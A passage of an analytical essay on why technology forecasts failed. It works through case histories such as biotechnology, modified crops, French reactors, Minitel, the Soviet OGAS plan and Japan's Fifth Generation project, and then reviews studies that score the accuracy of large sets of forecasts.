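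But old companies could also succeed. Darby and Zucker followed 38 members of the American pharmaceutical manufacturers' association from 1975 to 1999. They counted a firm as adopting biotechnology if its staff had published with one of 327 leading gene discoverers. Twelve of the 15 adopters survived, as independent companies or as the dominant partner in a merger, compared with four of the other 23. Stronger companies may have found it easier to attract such scientists, so the gap probably overstates how much biotechnology helped them survive.

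Europe is a better test, because its industry also relied on large, old companies. Xconomy's *Which Countries Excel in Creating New Drugs* (2014) summarises Robert Kneller's study of drugs that American regulators approved between 1998 and 2007. Universities or small biotechnology firms had originated about 61 per cent of the 118 American drugs, about 25 per cent of the 98 European ones and under 20 per cent of the 23 Japanese ones. Europe produced nearly as many of these drugs as the United States with an industry organised more like Japan's, though the totals include ordinary chemical drugs, in which European firms had long been strong.

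The pattern persisted among drugs that the same regulators approved from 2017 to 2022, whose origins Okuyama (2023) traced in *Strengthening the Competitiveness of Japan's Pharmaceutical Industry*. American companies and universities made up 55 per cent of the originators, European ones 28 per cent and Japanese ones 10 per cent. All the Japanese companies among them were founded before 1980, while about half of the American companies were founded in 1990 or later. The most productive Japanese company, Kyowa Kirin, created five of the drugs. Three were new kinds of antibody, which it developed with the university researchers who had found their targets. This suggests that an old company could do well if it worked closely with academic scientists.

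Start-ups and conglomerates are both firms, so favoring the wrong one is not a mistake about the kind of actor. If the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had imagined Japan full of start-ups but still believed that production would soon decide the contest, it would still have named Japan. Without that belief, Japan would have lost its main advantage. OTA's error was therefore mostly about technical difficulty and timing, because it underestimated how long discovery would remain the hard part. People who feared the money of MITI, Japan's trade and industry ministry, did mistake the kind of actor, an error OTA largely avoided. The state that did most for biotechnology was the American one, as a funder of research.

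OTA also forecast only that Japan would be a leading competitor, which it arguably was in 1990 if one counts patents. China now challenges the United States, but it was not among the twelve foreign countries in OTA's appendix. Georgetown University's *Over the Past Decade, Early-Stage Drug Innovation Shifted Toward China* (2026) reports that China's share of early-stage drug programmes rose from 8 per cent in 2015 to 32 per cent in 2024, while the American share fell from 48 to 37 per cent. A programme here is one drug for one disease, and most will never reach patients. According to Axios' *China's rise threatens the drug world's status quo* (2026), large Western companies usually license the successful ones and bring them to market. ITIF is a think tank that wants Washington to do more, yet its *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026) puts China's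 share of the global biotechnology market in 2024 at only 4.8 per cent, against 35 per cent for the United States.

China's government has targeted biotechnology, as Japan's did. But many of the Chinese companies are venture-backed start-ups, often led by scientists who trained in America, and in that respect they resemble Genentech more than the Japanese conglomerates of 1984.

### Amateur biologists

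Hobbyists opened the market for personal computers in the 1970s, and some scientists expected them to do the same in biology. The physicist Rob Carlson showed in *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies* (2003) that machines for reading and writing DNA were improving about as fast as computer chips. He thought that home molecular biology laboratories were not far off and that government restrictions would drive them into secrecy. In 2005 he wrote in *Wired* that the era of garage biology had arrived and that about $1,000 would buy the basic equipment second-hand.

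In *Our Biotech Future* (2007), the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that "domesticated" biotechnology would dominate the next fifty years at least as much as computers had dominated the previous fifty. He compared the public's view of genetic engineering as the business of companies such as Monsanto to the mathematician John von Neumann's view of computers as large central facilities. Dyson expected gardeners to breed roses with do-it-yourself kits and children to design pets, resulting in "an explosion of diversity of new living creatures". A reader wrote to The New York Review of Books, which had printed the essay, and accused him of using his prestige to promote another technological cure-all.

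Amateur laboratories did appear, and by 2013 newspapers were publishing worried articles about them. *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet 2013) presented the first survey of the movement. It covered 359 people, according to the industry news site SynBioBeta. Vice's *For the Most Part, DIY Biologists Are Not Working on Creating Pandemics* reports that only 8 per cent worked exclusively at home and that far more used a shared laboratory. It also quotes the remark that closets and garages are "metaphors that have been drawn from computer science". Grushkin had helped to found Genspace, a shared laboratory in Brooklyn, and had a reason to present amateurs as harmless, but that should not much affect the answers about where people worked.

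The cost of reading a human genome fell as Carlson forecast, from about $95 million in 2001 to roughly $500 in 2022. Although this forecast was right about price, unlike the one for home computers, amateurs did not take over biotechnology.

Prices fell, but the best equipment did not end up in homes. Modern sequencing machines are cheap per genome only when their owners use them heavily, so users post samples to a central facility. Most people who want a piece of DNA also order it from a specialised company. Biology moved some way towards the model of the 1960s computer utility, in which many users shared a central machine. Dyson had expected biology to escape that arrangement.

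Biology also requires more materials than programming. A programmer can run a program a thousand times for free, but every experiment uses up enzymes and other reagents. Many of these have to be kept frozen, and suppliers may not deliver them to a home address.

Laboratory skill is also harder to acquire than programming skill. A computer rejects a faulty program at once and often indicates the faulty line. An experiment can fail after several days because of a contaminated dish or a slightly wrong temperature, and the beginner sees only that nothing grew. People mostly learn to diagnose such failures by working beside someone experienced, which helps explain why amateurs gathered in shared laboratories.

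Regulation limited both what amateurs could do and what they could sell. In Germany, genetic engineering outside a licensed laboratory is illegal, and in 2017 the authorities reminded buyers of home kits that they risked a fine or prison. American rules are looser for low-risk experiments. But a biologist with a promising medicine still needs years of clinical trials, which normally only a company or a public body can afford, whereas Steve Wozniak could sell a home-made computer to another hobbyist straight away.

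Efforts to make glowing plants met several of these obstacles. In 2013 a group that had met at a community laboratory in California raised almost $500,000 from more than 8,000 people by promising them seeds for a plant that glowed in the dark. It never made one bright enough and gave up in 2017. In 2024 Light Bio, a company founded by academic researchers, began selling a glowing petunia to American gardeners after the Department of Agriculture cleared it. Dyson was right that gardeners would want such plants, but so far they buy them from a company instead of engineering their own.

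Dyson's fifty-year forecast runs until 2057, so it has not yet failed. Carlson and Dyson's main mistake was to assume that hobbyists would benefit most from cheap tools. They would have been close to right if they had instead expected small companies and student teams to benefit most.

### Modified crops and European supermarkets

The first widely planted modified crops were soybeans that survive a weedkiller, and maize and cotton that kill insect pests, all sold by seed companies to farmers. In 1984 OTA had identified resistance to pests and weedkillers as simple enough to transfer to important crops within a few years, which was about right. Farmers planted 1.7 million hectares of modified crops in 1996 and 190 million in 2019, mostly in North and South America. Forecasters who looked only at seed companies and farmers did well there.

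These forecasts did badly in Europe. EU farmers grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. In 2019 it covered about 112,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain, or 0.06 per cent of the world's area of modified crops.

British shoppers accepted modified food at first. In 1996 two supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled paste made from modified tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well. But that same year, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Modified soybeans also began to arrive from America mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. Greenpeace and other campaigners turned this into a national argument.

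The supermarkets then acted faster than any government. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, and in 1998 and 1999 they removed modified ingredients from their own brands. Ordinary soya cost little more, and the new crops offered shoppers nothing they would miss, so a chain that kept them took a risk for no gain. Several governments also refused to approve more crops, and the EU authorised no new ones between 1998 and 2004. A 2015 law let each EU country ban planting on its own territory, and most did. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to ease the rules for many gene-edited plants, which are made by altering existing genes without adding any from unrelated species.

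The opponents blocked only part of the trade in modified crops. The EU still imports large quantities of modified soya for animal feed. EU law requires a label on modified food but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate modified feed, so shoppers rarely think about the feed.

Europe would have planted less than America in any case, because it grows little soya or cotton. Spain gives a rough idea of how much the opposition reduced planting. In peak years, Spanish farmers sowed the modified variety on about a third of their maize land. At that rate, EU farmers would have sown it on about 5 million of their roughly 15 million hectares of maize, some 45 times the actual area. That estimate is probably too high, because the insect the variety kills does less damage further north, but even a tenth of it would be several times the actual area.

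Opponents also influenced growers elsewhere. Monsanto withdrew a modified potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other American buyers avoided it. In 2004 it shelved a modified wheat, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

A forecaster in the early 1990s could have anticipated some of this. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had placed public perception last among its ten factors, and had expected it to matter more in the United States than in Europe or Japan. By 1991 OTA was reporting that European opposition had led to laws that discouraged field trials. Denmark had banned the release of modified organisms without a minister's permission, and a German court had stopped construction of a test plant for modified insulin in 1989. Of 212 field tests that researchers worldwide had planned or carried out, 132 were in the United States and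 48 in ten European countries.

The opposition also had limits, since German patients went on to use the insulin. Callan observed in 1996 that people distrusted biotechnology most where a conventional product was easily available. Diabetics had a stronger reason to accept insulin made by modified bacteria than shoppers had to accept modified tomatoes.

The forecast for Europe would have been correct if it had included the actors that blocked modified crops, even with the same assumptions about costs and farmers' demand. This makes modified crops a clearer case of a mistaken assumption about actors than nuclear power, where weak demand for electricity caused much of the forecast error.

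### The 2008 forecast of a terrorist attack

In December 2008 a US congressional commission on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism published *World at Risk*. The commission judged that unless governments acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

The commission worried more about trained biologists turning to terrorism than about terrorists learning biology. The available evidence supported this view. The FBI had concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having plenty of money and some scientifically trained members.

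No attack that most people would recognise as the one the commission forecast took place by the deadline, though this depends partly on definitions. In 2013 somebody posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator. American law classes a toxin weapon of any size as a weapon of mass destruction, but nobody died. The Syrian government killed hundreds of people with nerve gas that August, but it was a state. The forecast applied only if the world failed to act decisively, but this does little to excuse it, because in January 2010 the commission itself gave the US government a failing grade for its readiness to respond to a biological attack.

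The five years without an attack count somewhat against the forecast but do not refute it. "More likely than not" means any probability above 50 per cent. If the commission meant 60 per cent, it gave a 40 per cent chance to no attack, and events with a 40 per cent chance happen often. Suppose a sceptic had given no attack a 90 per cent chance. Someone who began by trusting the two equally should afterwards trust the sceptic more, by 90 to 40, or about 69 per cent to 31. To find out whether a forecaster regularly exaggerates, one needs many of that forecaster's probabilities, and the commission published only this one.

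## Countries where a different actor took the lead

Comparing countries that encountered the same technology at about the same time, but with different actors in charge, can isolate some of the actor's effect, though never all of it. American utilities abandoned about half of the reactors they ordered, and nobody can know how many a single state company would have finished had it been in charge in the 1970s. France is the closest comparison, because one state company ordered all of its reactors.

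### French reactors after 1974

Most forecasters of nuclear capacity imagined only a planner who compared costs and built the cheapest power stations, and France had such a planner. Électricité de France (EDF), the state monopoly, ordered every plant and managed its construction. A commission called PEON, where the main nuclear bodies settled their differences, advised it. In March 1974, after the oil price rise, the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a huge building programme. The Economist's *If nuclear power had taken off* (2020), an imagined history that starts from the real announcement, gives the plan as 80 plants within a decade and 170 by 2000.

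France built 58 pressurised water reactors, according to Grubler's *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009). It connected about 50 GW of this capacity to the grid between 1980 and 1990, and the reactors came to supply nearly 80 per cent of the country's electricity. Construction took 76 months on average, compared with 108 months in a sample of American plants. Grubler attributes this speed mainly to how few people had a say. State engineers from the same elite schools ran the ministry, EDF and the atomic energy commission. Regulators never acted independently of them, and the protests of 1975 to 1977 did not change the programme.

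Goodman and Krymm had expected reactors to supply more than half of the world's electricity by 2000. In France, where no actor effectively blocked nuclear power, reactors supplied far more than half of the country's electricity.

The forecasts of electricity demand still turned out too high. In 1964 the official experts assumed that consumption would double every ten years. According to Global Chance's table of their forecasts, this was almost exactly right for 1965 and 7 per cent too high for 1970, but a third too high for 1985. In 1973 PEON forecast 750 terawatt-hours for 2000, about three-quarters more than the actual 430. Even in 1979, after several years of slower growth, the commission expected 530 to 700. Consumption grew by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1975 to 2000, half the old rate.

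PEON's last reports projected 158 GW of nuclear capacity for 2000, about two and a half times what France built. At 70 per cent of full output, those reactors would have generated about 970 terawatt-hours, more than any of PEON's own forecasts of demand for that year. About 40 GW of the total was to come from fast breeders, reactors that make more fuel than they use. In 1976 André Giraud, the head of France's atomic energy commission, expected 540 fast breeders worldwide by 2000, according to Global Chance. France built one full-size breeder and shut it down permanently in the late 1990s.

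Assuming the right actor does not correct an error about demand, and may even make it more expensive. American utilities responded to weak demand by cancelling 138 reactors, while the French utility EDF cancelled none. When a new government slowed the French programme in the early 1980s, it cut the next two years' orders only from nine reactors to six, as Papers Past's *Glut of energy embarrasses France* reported in 1983. An internal review had found that the country needed no more reactors for its electricity but that a few would preserve the industry and its skills.

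EDF then had to find uses for the surplus. It exported about a fifth of its nuclear output, or what a dozen reactors produced, and ran many of the others below full power. It also promoted electric heating, which builders put into two-thirds of new homes. Some of the 430 terawatt-hours was therefore demand that the state had stimulated, so the forecasts were further off than the figures suggest.

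The French record also helps explain why American reactors became so expensive. After inflation, the cost of building a kilowatt of capacity in France more than tripled between the first and last generations of reactors, with no independent regulator or successful lawsuit to drive it up. Komanoff estimated a sixfold rise in the United States. Much of the American increase probably came from the growing complexity of the plants, which a change of actor would not have removed. But the French state also added costs by moving from a tested design by the American company Westinghouse to a wholly French one, whose four reactors took an average of 126 months each to build, and by stretching out the last orders to keep people in work.

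### Minitel and its neighbours

The French state ran a second large programme in the same years, and this time two neighbours attempted nearly the same thing. Videotex was a service that sent pages of text from distant computers over the telephone line to a screen at home. Britain's Post Office opened one, Prestel, in 1979. The West German post office launched Bildschirmtext in 1984. In France the telecommunications authority, the DGT, ran Teletel, which people knew by the name of its terminal, the Minitel. Schneider, Charon and colleagues (1991), in *The Dynamics of Videotex Development in Britain, France and Germany*, compared the three and collected the forecasts, which missed in opposite directions:

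| Country | Forecast of subscribers | Actual number around 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 11 million by 1989 | about 150,000 |
| West Germany | 3.6 million by 1990 | 250,000 |
| France | 1 million by 1990 | more than 5 million |

State bodies promoted videotex in Britain, West Germany and France, but only the French one supplied the terminals. In Britain and West Germany, customers had to buy a television set with a special decoder, and the post offices relied on television manufacturers to make one cheaply. Manufacturers would not commit to making large numbers until there were customers, customers would not pay high prices for a service with little on it, and companies would not write services for so few customers. In France, the DGT bought simple terminals from three manufacturers for about 1,000 francs each and lent them free to telephone subscribers as a replacement for the printed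 directory.

The DGT then left nearly everything else to private companies, which ran services on their own computers. Customers paid by the minute on their telephone bill, and the DGT passed a share to the companies. Prestel, by contrast, had begun by keeping all its pages on the Post Office's machines. The looser French arrangement let users do things nobody had planned, above all exchange messages with strangers. Around 1983 French experts thought professionals were the natural market, but by 1987 chat services, many of them about sex, accounted for nearly half of all consumer calls.

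According to Schneider and colleagues, the British and German post offices made optimistic forecasts because they needed to persuade manufacturers and publishers to invest. Even the most pessimistic German forecast was for a million subscribers within a short time. The DGT had less need to persuade anyone because it was paying for the terminals itself.

If Britain's Post Office had also given terminals away and done as well as the DGT did in France, which had about the same population, it would have had some five million subscribers in 1989. That is more than thirty times the actual number but less than half the forecast. Relying on television manufacturers, who would not do the job, thus accounts for a little under half of the British shortfall, and the rest looks like an error about demand. On the same assumption, the West German forecast would have been too low. This comparison is about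 as close as any of these cases comes to a clean test of how much the choice of actor mattered, because the technology, date and customers were so similar.

Minitel's peak reach is uncertain. Trecolle and Murutampunzi (2012), in *France pulls plug on Internet forerunner Minitel*, say it reached nine million homes. The annual series in the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998) never rises above 6.5 million terminals, the figure for October 1993, when about a fifth of homes had one. The nine million probably comes from a France Télécom estimate for the end of 1999, quoted in *The Minitel*, that also counted personal computers able to reach the service. By either measure, Minitel was far ahead of comparable services. In 1994, 1.2 million French households had bought something by Minitel, while 800,000 American households had bought something over the internet, although the United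 States had more than four times the population.

The arrangements that had helped Minitel later held it back. France Télécom charged by the minute, so it earned more from a slow service than from a fast one. The terminal still had a black-and-white screen with no links or icons, and the state could only rarely replace millions of them at public expense. Few other countries adopted the system. When France Télécom closed it on 30 June 2012, about 400,000 terminals were still in use, many on farms.

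Some people blamed Minitel for delaying the internet in France, and the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned in 1997 that it could hold back newer technologies. The share of French homes with a personal computer rose only from 11 to 14 per cent between 1990 and 1995, while the American share rose from 15 to over 25 per cent. But Italy, which had no Minitel, was also at 14 per cent in 1995. France did adopt the internet late, but it is hard to say how much of the delay Minitel caused.

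### The Soviet plan for a national computer network

In the 1960s, Soviet enthusiasts for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, wanted to link computer centres across the country and use them to plan the whole economy. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes how the idea alarmed American officials. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might run whole industries by "feedback control employing self-teaching computers", and that if America went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". A 1965 CIA report predicted that the Soviet Union would connect its regional computer centres by 1967.

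In 1967 the Moscow institute responsible for developing the system received its first computer. The machine was slow, and the institute had to install it in a local high school because it had no building. The institute's first computer network connected that machine to one in Leningrad. The CIA's analysts had mistaken the scientists' publicity for government policy.

The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov presented the most ambitious Soviet plan for a national computer network to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, at the Kremlin on 1 October 1970, according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*. His All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, would take thirty years, 20 billion roubles and 300,000 operators, according to the New East Digital Archive. The finance minister opposed the plan and ministries quarrelled over which of them would run it, according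 to the podcast The History of Computing (2020), which summarises the historian Benjamin Peters's book. OGAS never received full approval. By 1989 it had "slipped into history", according to Peters, as quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*.

Peters (2016) blames the Soviet Union's failure to build a nationwide civilian computer network on unregulated competition between institutions that each protected its own interests. He rejects backward technology as the explanation because the Soviet armed forces had working computer networks. ARPANET, by contrast, grew out of cooperative research that the American state funded.

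A reviewer for Furtherfield calls this thesis specious and complains that Peters neglects the Soviet computer industry. The complaint has some force because computers were scarce. In 1968 all of Lithuania had nine, and organisations that obtained one seldom shared it. The armed forces got scarce equipment first, so their success shows that Soviet engineers could build a computer network, but not that civilian planners had the machines for one. The shortage alone ruled out the CIA's date of 1967. Peters's account is more convincing for the next twenty years, when Soviet factories were making copies of IBM computers in quantity. Glushkov's plan to reorganise the Soviet economy was also much larger than ARPANET, which began by connecting four research computers.

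Peters's argument gives forecasters a reason not to treat "the state" as a single actor. A forecaster who correctly named the state as the only possible builder would still have been wrong about OGAS without accounting for the several ministries that could each block the others. The United States was divided in a similar way on a smaller scale, with one department's research agency backing TCP/IP while another department promoted OSI.

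Rivalry inside a state does not always stop a project. France's telecommunications authority, the DGT, and its broadcasting agency were old rivals, and Schneider and colleagues think this rivalry made a television-based service almost inconceivable. The DGT went ahead alone with its own terminal, and that terminal was the main reason the French service succeeded. The DGT could do this because it already had the money, telephone lines and customers, whereas OGAS needed data, and therefore consent, from every ministry whose power it threatened.

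### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 MITI, the Japanese trade and industry ministry that American officials also feared in biotechnology, began a programme to build a new type of computer. Its designers considered this the fifth generation of computers, the first having used vacuum tubes and the fourth chips packed with circuits. The new machine would run many processors in parallel and use formal logic, programmed in Prolog, to draw conclusions from stored facts. Users would specify the result they wanted, without having to program the steps. Shapiro (1992), who evaluated the project at its end, recalled that it was also meant to refute the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' science.

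In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck expected Japan's Fifth Generation computer project to give the country the lead in artificial intelligence unless the United States made a comparable effort. The forecast seemed credible because Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in cars and memory chips, and Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had received much of the credit. In a draft review of the book, held in the SAILDART archive as *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy wrote that he thought Japan was trying to break its habit of copying.

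The project ran until 1992 and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Its engineers, around 100 young people, built five models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum describes the machines as the fastest of their kind. But a New York Times report of June 1992, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

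American companies responded to the Japanese announcement by forming a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The Defense Department began its own large programme, which included self-steering tanks, but neither effort decided the outcome. Meanwhile, American firms were selling ever faster general-purpose computers, and by the late 1980s an ordinary workstation could run many AI programs about as well as a special machine that cost far more. These computers overtook the Japanese project and ruined American companies such as Symbolics that had built special computers for AI.

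Symbolics, a private company that made a similar technical bet, also lost, so it is doubtful that the forecast failed because it relied on MITI rather than on firms. The main error was the technical belief that intelligence would come from logic running on purpose-built hardware. The state probably contributed to the failure by persisting with its plan. The New York Times observed that Japan's ability to stay with a long-term plan, usually considered a strength, had become a liability once the industry changed direction.

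Feigenbaum and McCorduck also overestimated the influence of the Japanese government, whose project had a budget of about $38 million a year, while IBM alone was spending billions a year on research and development. Judging their forecast at a later date changes the verdict less than it does for Minitel. AI eventually came to depend on thousands of processors working in parallel, as the project's designers had expected, but the systems that used them learned from data instead of reasoning by formal rules, and Japan did not lead in building them.

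### What limits these comparisons

Comparisons between countries are weakest where the reasons for choosing an actor also affected the result. France put the state in charge of reactors partly because it had little oil or gas and generated most of its electricity from imported oil. Those conditions would have encouraged reactor building under any owner. The DGT could give away terminals because it had just modernised the telephone system, ministers trusted it, and France's television industry was too weak to object. Britain's telephone service was under attack in the same years and soon lost its monopoly. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the three countries could not have made identical choices. If so, the imagined case in which the British Post Office lends out five million terminals is useful for arithmetic, but Britain could hardly have adopted that policy. Grubler likewise doubts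 that other countries could repeat the French reactor programme, or that France could today.

The cases also influenced each other. French and German planners watched Prestel fail before they settled their own designs. Roy Bright, who had worked on Prestel before he became a manager at Teletel, listed Prestel's lessons in 1982: customers would not pay much of the cost, television manufacturers would not commit themselves early, and a central system adapted badly. Part of the French advantage therefore came from going later. Most of the reactors that France ordered in the 1970s followed American designs, and the Texas consortium was formed to beat the Japanese project.

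The countries also differ in size and markets. An American computer maker sold to the largest market in the world, while a Soviet institute had no customers and waited for an allocation. Four comparisons are too few to average out such differences, particularly when two of them concern France in the same fifteen years.

Cases from individual countries can still test a general claim, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. French reactor costs count against the claim that lawsuits and regulators alone made reactors expensive, and Minitel counts against the claim that states cannot launch a consumer service. Estimating how much the type of actor usually matters would require a fair sample of countries. That sample would have to include countries where a state programme did roughly what its planners expected, although historians have less reason to write about them.

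## Studies that score large sets of forecasts

People retell failed forecasts more often than accurate ones, especially those that make a good story. A head of IBM predicting a market for five computers makes a better story than a planner assuming the wrong interest rate. Famous failures therefore probably overrepresent forecasts that overlooked the people who mattered, and collecting more of them cannot show how common that mistake is.

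Some famous failed forecasts also look less foolish in their original sources. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), traced early forecasts about AI to their sources. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, reported in 1973, only 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought they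 would take more than fifty.

### Six sets of forecasts

A fairer method is to check every forecast in a collection. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) did this for predictions by Americans. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US research organisation, listed a hundred innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate them in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

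Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues analysed a larger collection of forecasts, drawn from many documents and paid for by the US Defense Department, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Carie Mullins, a co-author, then did the same for Muehlhauser's employer in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), using forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti scored what writers in the 1990s had expected armies to have by 2020. The programmer Dan Luu scored the forecasts of well-known futurists.

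| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under half |
| Albright | 100 from 1967, for 2000 | Judges' average rating was "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 about technology | Event came within 30% of the forecast span | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents, ten or more years ahead | The same | 35% |
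| Kott and Perconti | 81 about military technology, for 2020 | A tested system existed in any country | 76% (average score) |
| Luu | Futurists on a Wikipedia list | Luu's own reading | 3%, 7% and 10% for the three with enough clear predictions |

### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the spread in scores comes from the definition of a hit. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any country had a tested system, if it was for sale, or if it was in use, even experimentally. They deliberately ignored whether armies had bought it in quantity, because that depends on politics and war. Their 76 per cent figure therefore measures how well forecasters predicted what engineers could build.

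Some of Kahn and Wiener's failed forecasts might have passed that test. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, pointed out that automated department stores are feasible but people do not want them. Albright's judges gave one of their lowest ratings to the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. The US Atomic Energy Commission set off such explosions until 1973 and stopped partly because of public opposition. Kahn and Wiener may have overlooked an actor who could block the technology, but the judges' scale, which ran from "Bingo" to "What?", had no way to record that kind of mistake.

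Kott and Perconti's set also contains forecasts that contradict each other. For example, one writer expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and another expected none on any vehicle. At most one forecast in such a pair can come true, which helps explain why forecasts about weapons aimed at visible targets scored only 50 per cent. These contradictions also explain a little of the gap between forecasts about physical technologies, which scored 65 per cent, and those about information technologies, which scored 87 per cent.

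The 30 per cent rule lets a ten-year forecast miss by three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Mullins found that forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did as well as ten-year ones, and the extra leeway may be part of the reason. It cannot be the whole reason, because Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply with distance under the same rule. Muehlhauser's employer had picked Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may also have raised the long-range scores.

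A score also means little unless the reader knows how hard the forecasts were. Mullins estimated that random guesses would hit 21 per cent of the time. The RAND Corporation's 1964 expert survey, by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, used the Delphi method, which questions panels of specialists over several rounds and shows them a summary of the group's answers each time. It did worse than Mullins's estimate for random guesses, with 11 hits among the 61 forecasts he could check. That is 18 per cent, although Mullins's table gives 16.4, the figure for ten hits. Only about a third of the events had happened at all by 2018.

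Mullins nevertheless concluded that every method beat guessing. The statistical test could not show this for the expert survey, because it assumed that each method was at least as good as a guess and would reject that assumption only on strong evidence. With about sixty forecasts, a score slightly below 21 per cent is not strong evidence either way. Forecasts from models, scenarios and trends clearly beat the guess. But Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds the 21 per cent baseline unconvincing.

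He adds that many forecasts are too vague to check and that forecasters seldom gave probabilities. RAND forecast, for example, that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This is close to the computer utility, and whether it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to stating probabilities. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their hundred innovations, and they described another 25 "less likely" ones as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) converts those odds, from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, into probabilities of 17 to 83 per cent, so each of the hundred should have been more than 83 per cent likely. About 45 per cent came true.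 On that reading Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, but nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same list, so it is hard to say whether anyone would have done better.

Accuracy scores also depend on who does the scoring. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86 per cent accuracy, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu checked the same list and arrived at 7 per cent. According to the blog Andy Hinesight, Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent, and other futurists who scored their own forecasts got about 67 per cent. In *Predictions Scorecard*, the roboticist Brooks (2019) avoided vagueness by attaching dates to his predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He also scores his own predictions, but readers can check his scores against the dates.

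The studies agree that forecasts about computing and communication do better than others. Their success rate in Albright's study was about 80 per cent, against less than 50 in every other field. Albright attributes this to falling costs and rising performance, trends that were already visible in 1967. The forecasts could succeed even though the computer utility failed, because Kahn and Wiener mostly forecast what people would do with a technology and left out who would supply it. One of the four best-rated forecasts, "pervasive business use of computers", would have come true whether companies bought computers or rented time on somebody else's.

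### Assumptions and methods

The most direct evidence that assumptions matter comes from *Forecasting* (Ascher, 1978), which compared fifty years of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with the outcomes. Ascher concluded that a forecast's accuracy depended more on its core assumptions than on its method, which mostly works out what the assumptions imply. The worst errors often came from "assumption drag", in which forecasters keep an assumption after the facts have changed. Population forecasters who went on expecting the low birth rates of the 1930s missed the baby boom. The planners who kept the old growth rate of electricity demand in their 1975 nuclear forecasts made the same kind of mistake.

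Fye and colleagues seem to disagree, since only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy in their data. Quantitative methods did best, especially on dates, while experts were better at predicting whether something would happen at all. But Fye and colleagues did not record assumptions, so they could not compare their influence with that of the method. Forecasters also tend to use quantitative methods where good data exist, and those subjects may be easier to forecast. Muehlhauser similarly objects that nearly all such studies lack an experiment, which makes it hard to tell which factor produced the accuracy.

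Economists have measured the effect of assumptions on forecast errors. German forecasting institutes publish the oil price, exchange rate and growth in world trade they assume when forecasting national output. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) calculated how much better the forecasts would have been with every assumption correct and the rest unchanged. The typical error would have fallen from 1.52 to 1.13 percentage points, or by about a quarter. Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025) extended this work with another statistical method and a new set of published forecasts and assumptions. The calculation applies the test question from the case histories to hundreds of numbers instead of one story. It is possible because the institutes write down their assumptions, whereas technology forecasters seldom write down who they think will build or block a technology.

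### The missing column

None of these studies recorded whether forecasts failed because they assumed the wrong kind of actor, so nobody knows how often this happens.

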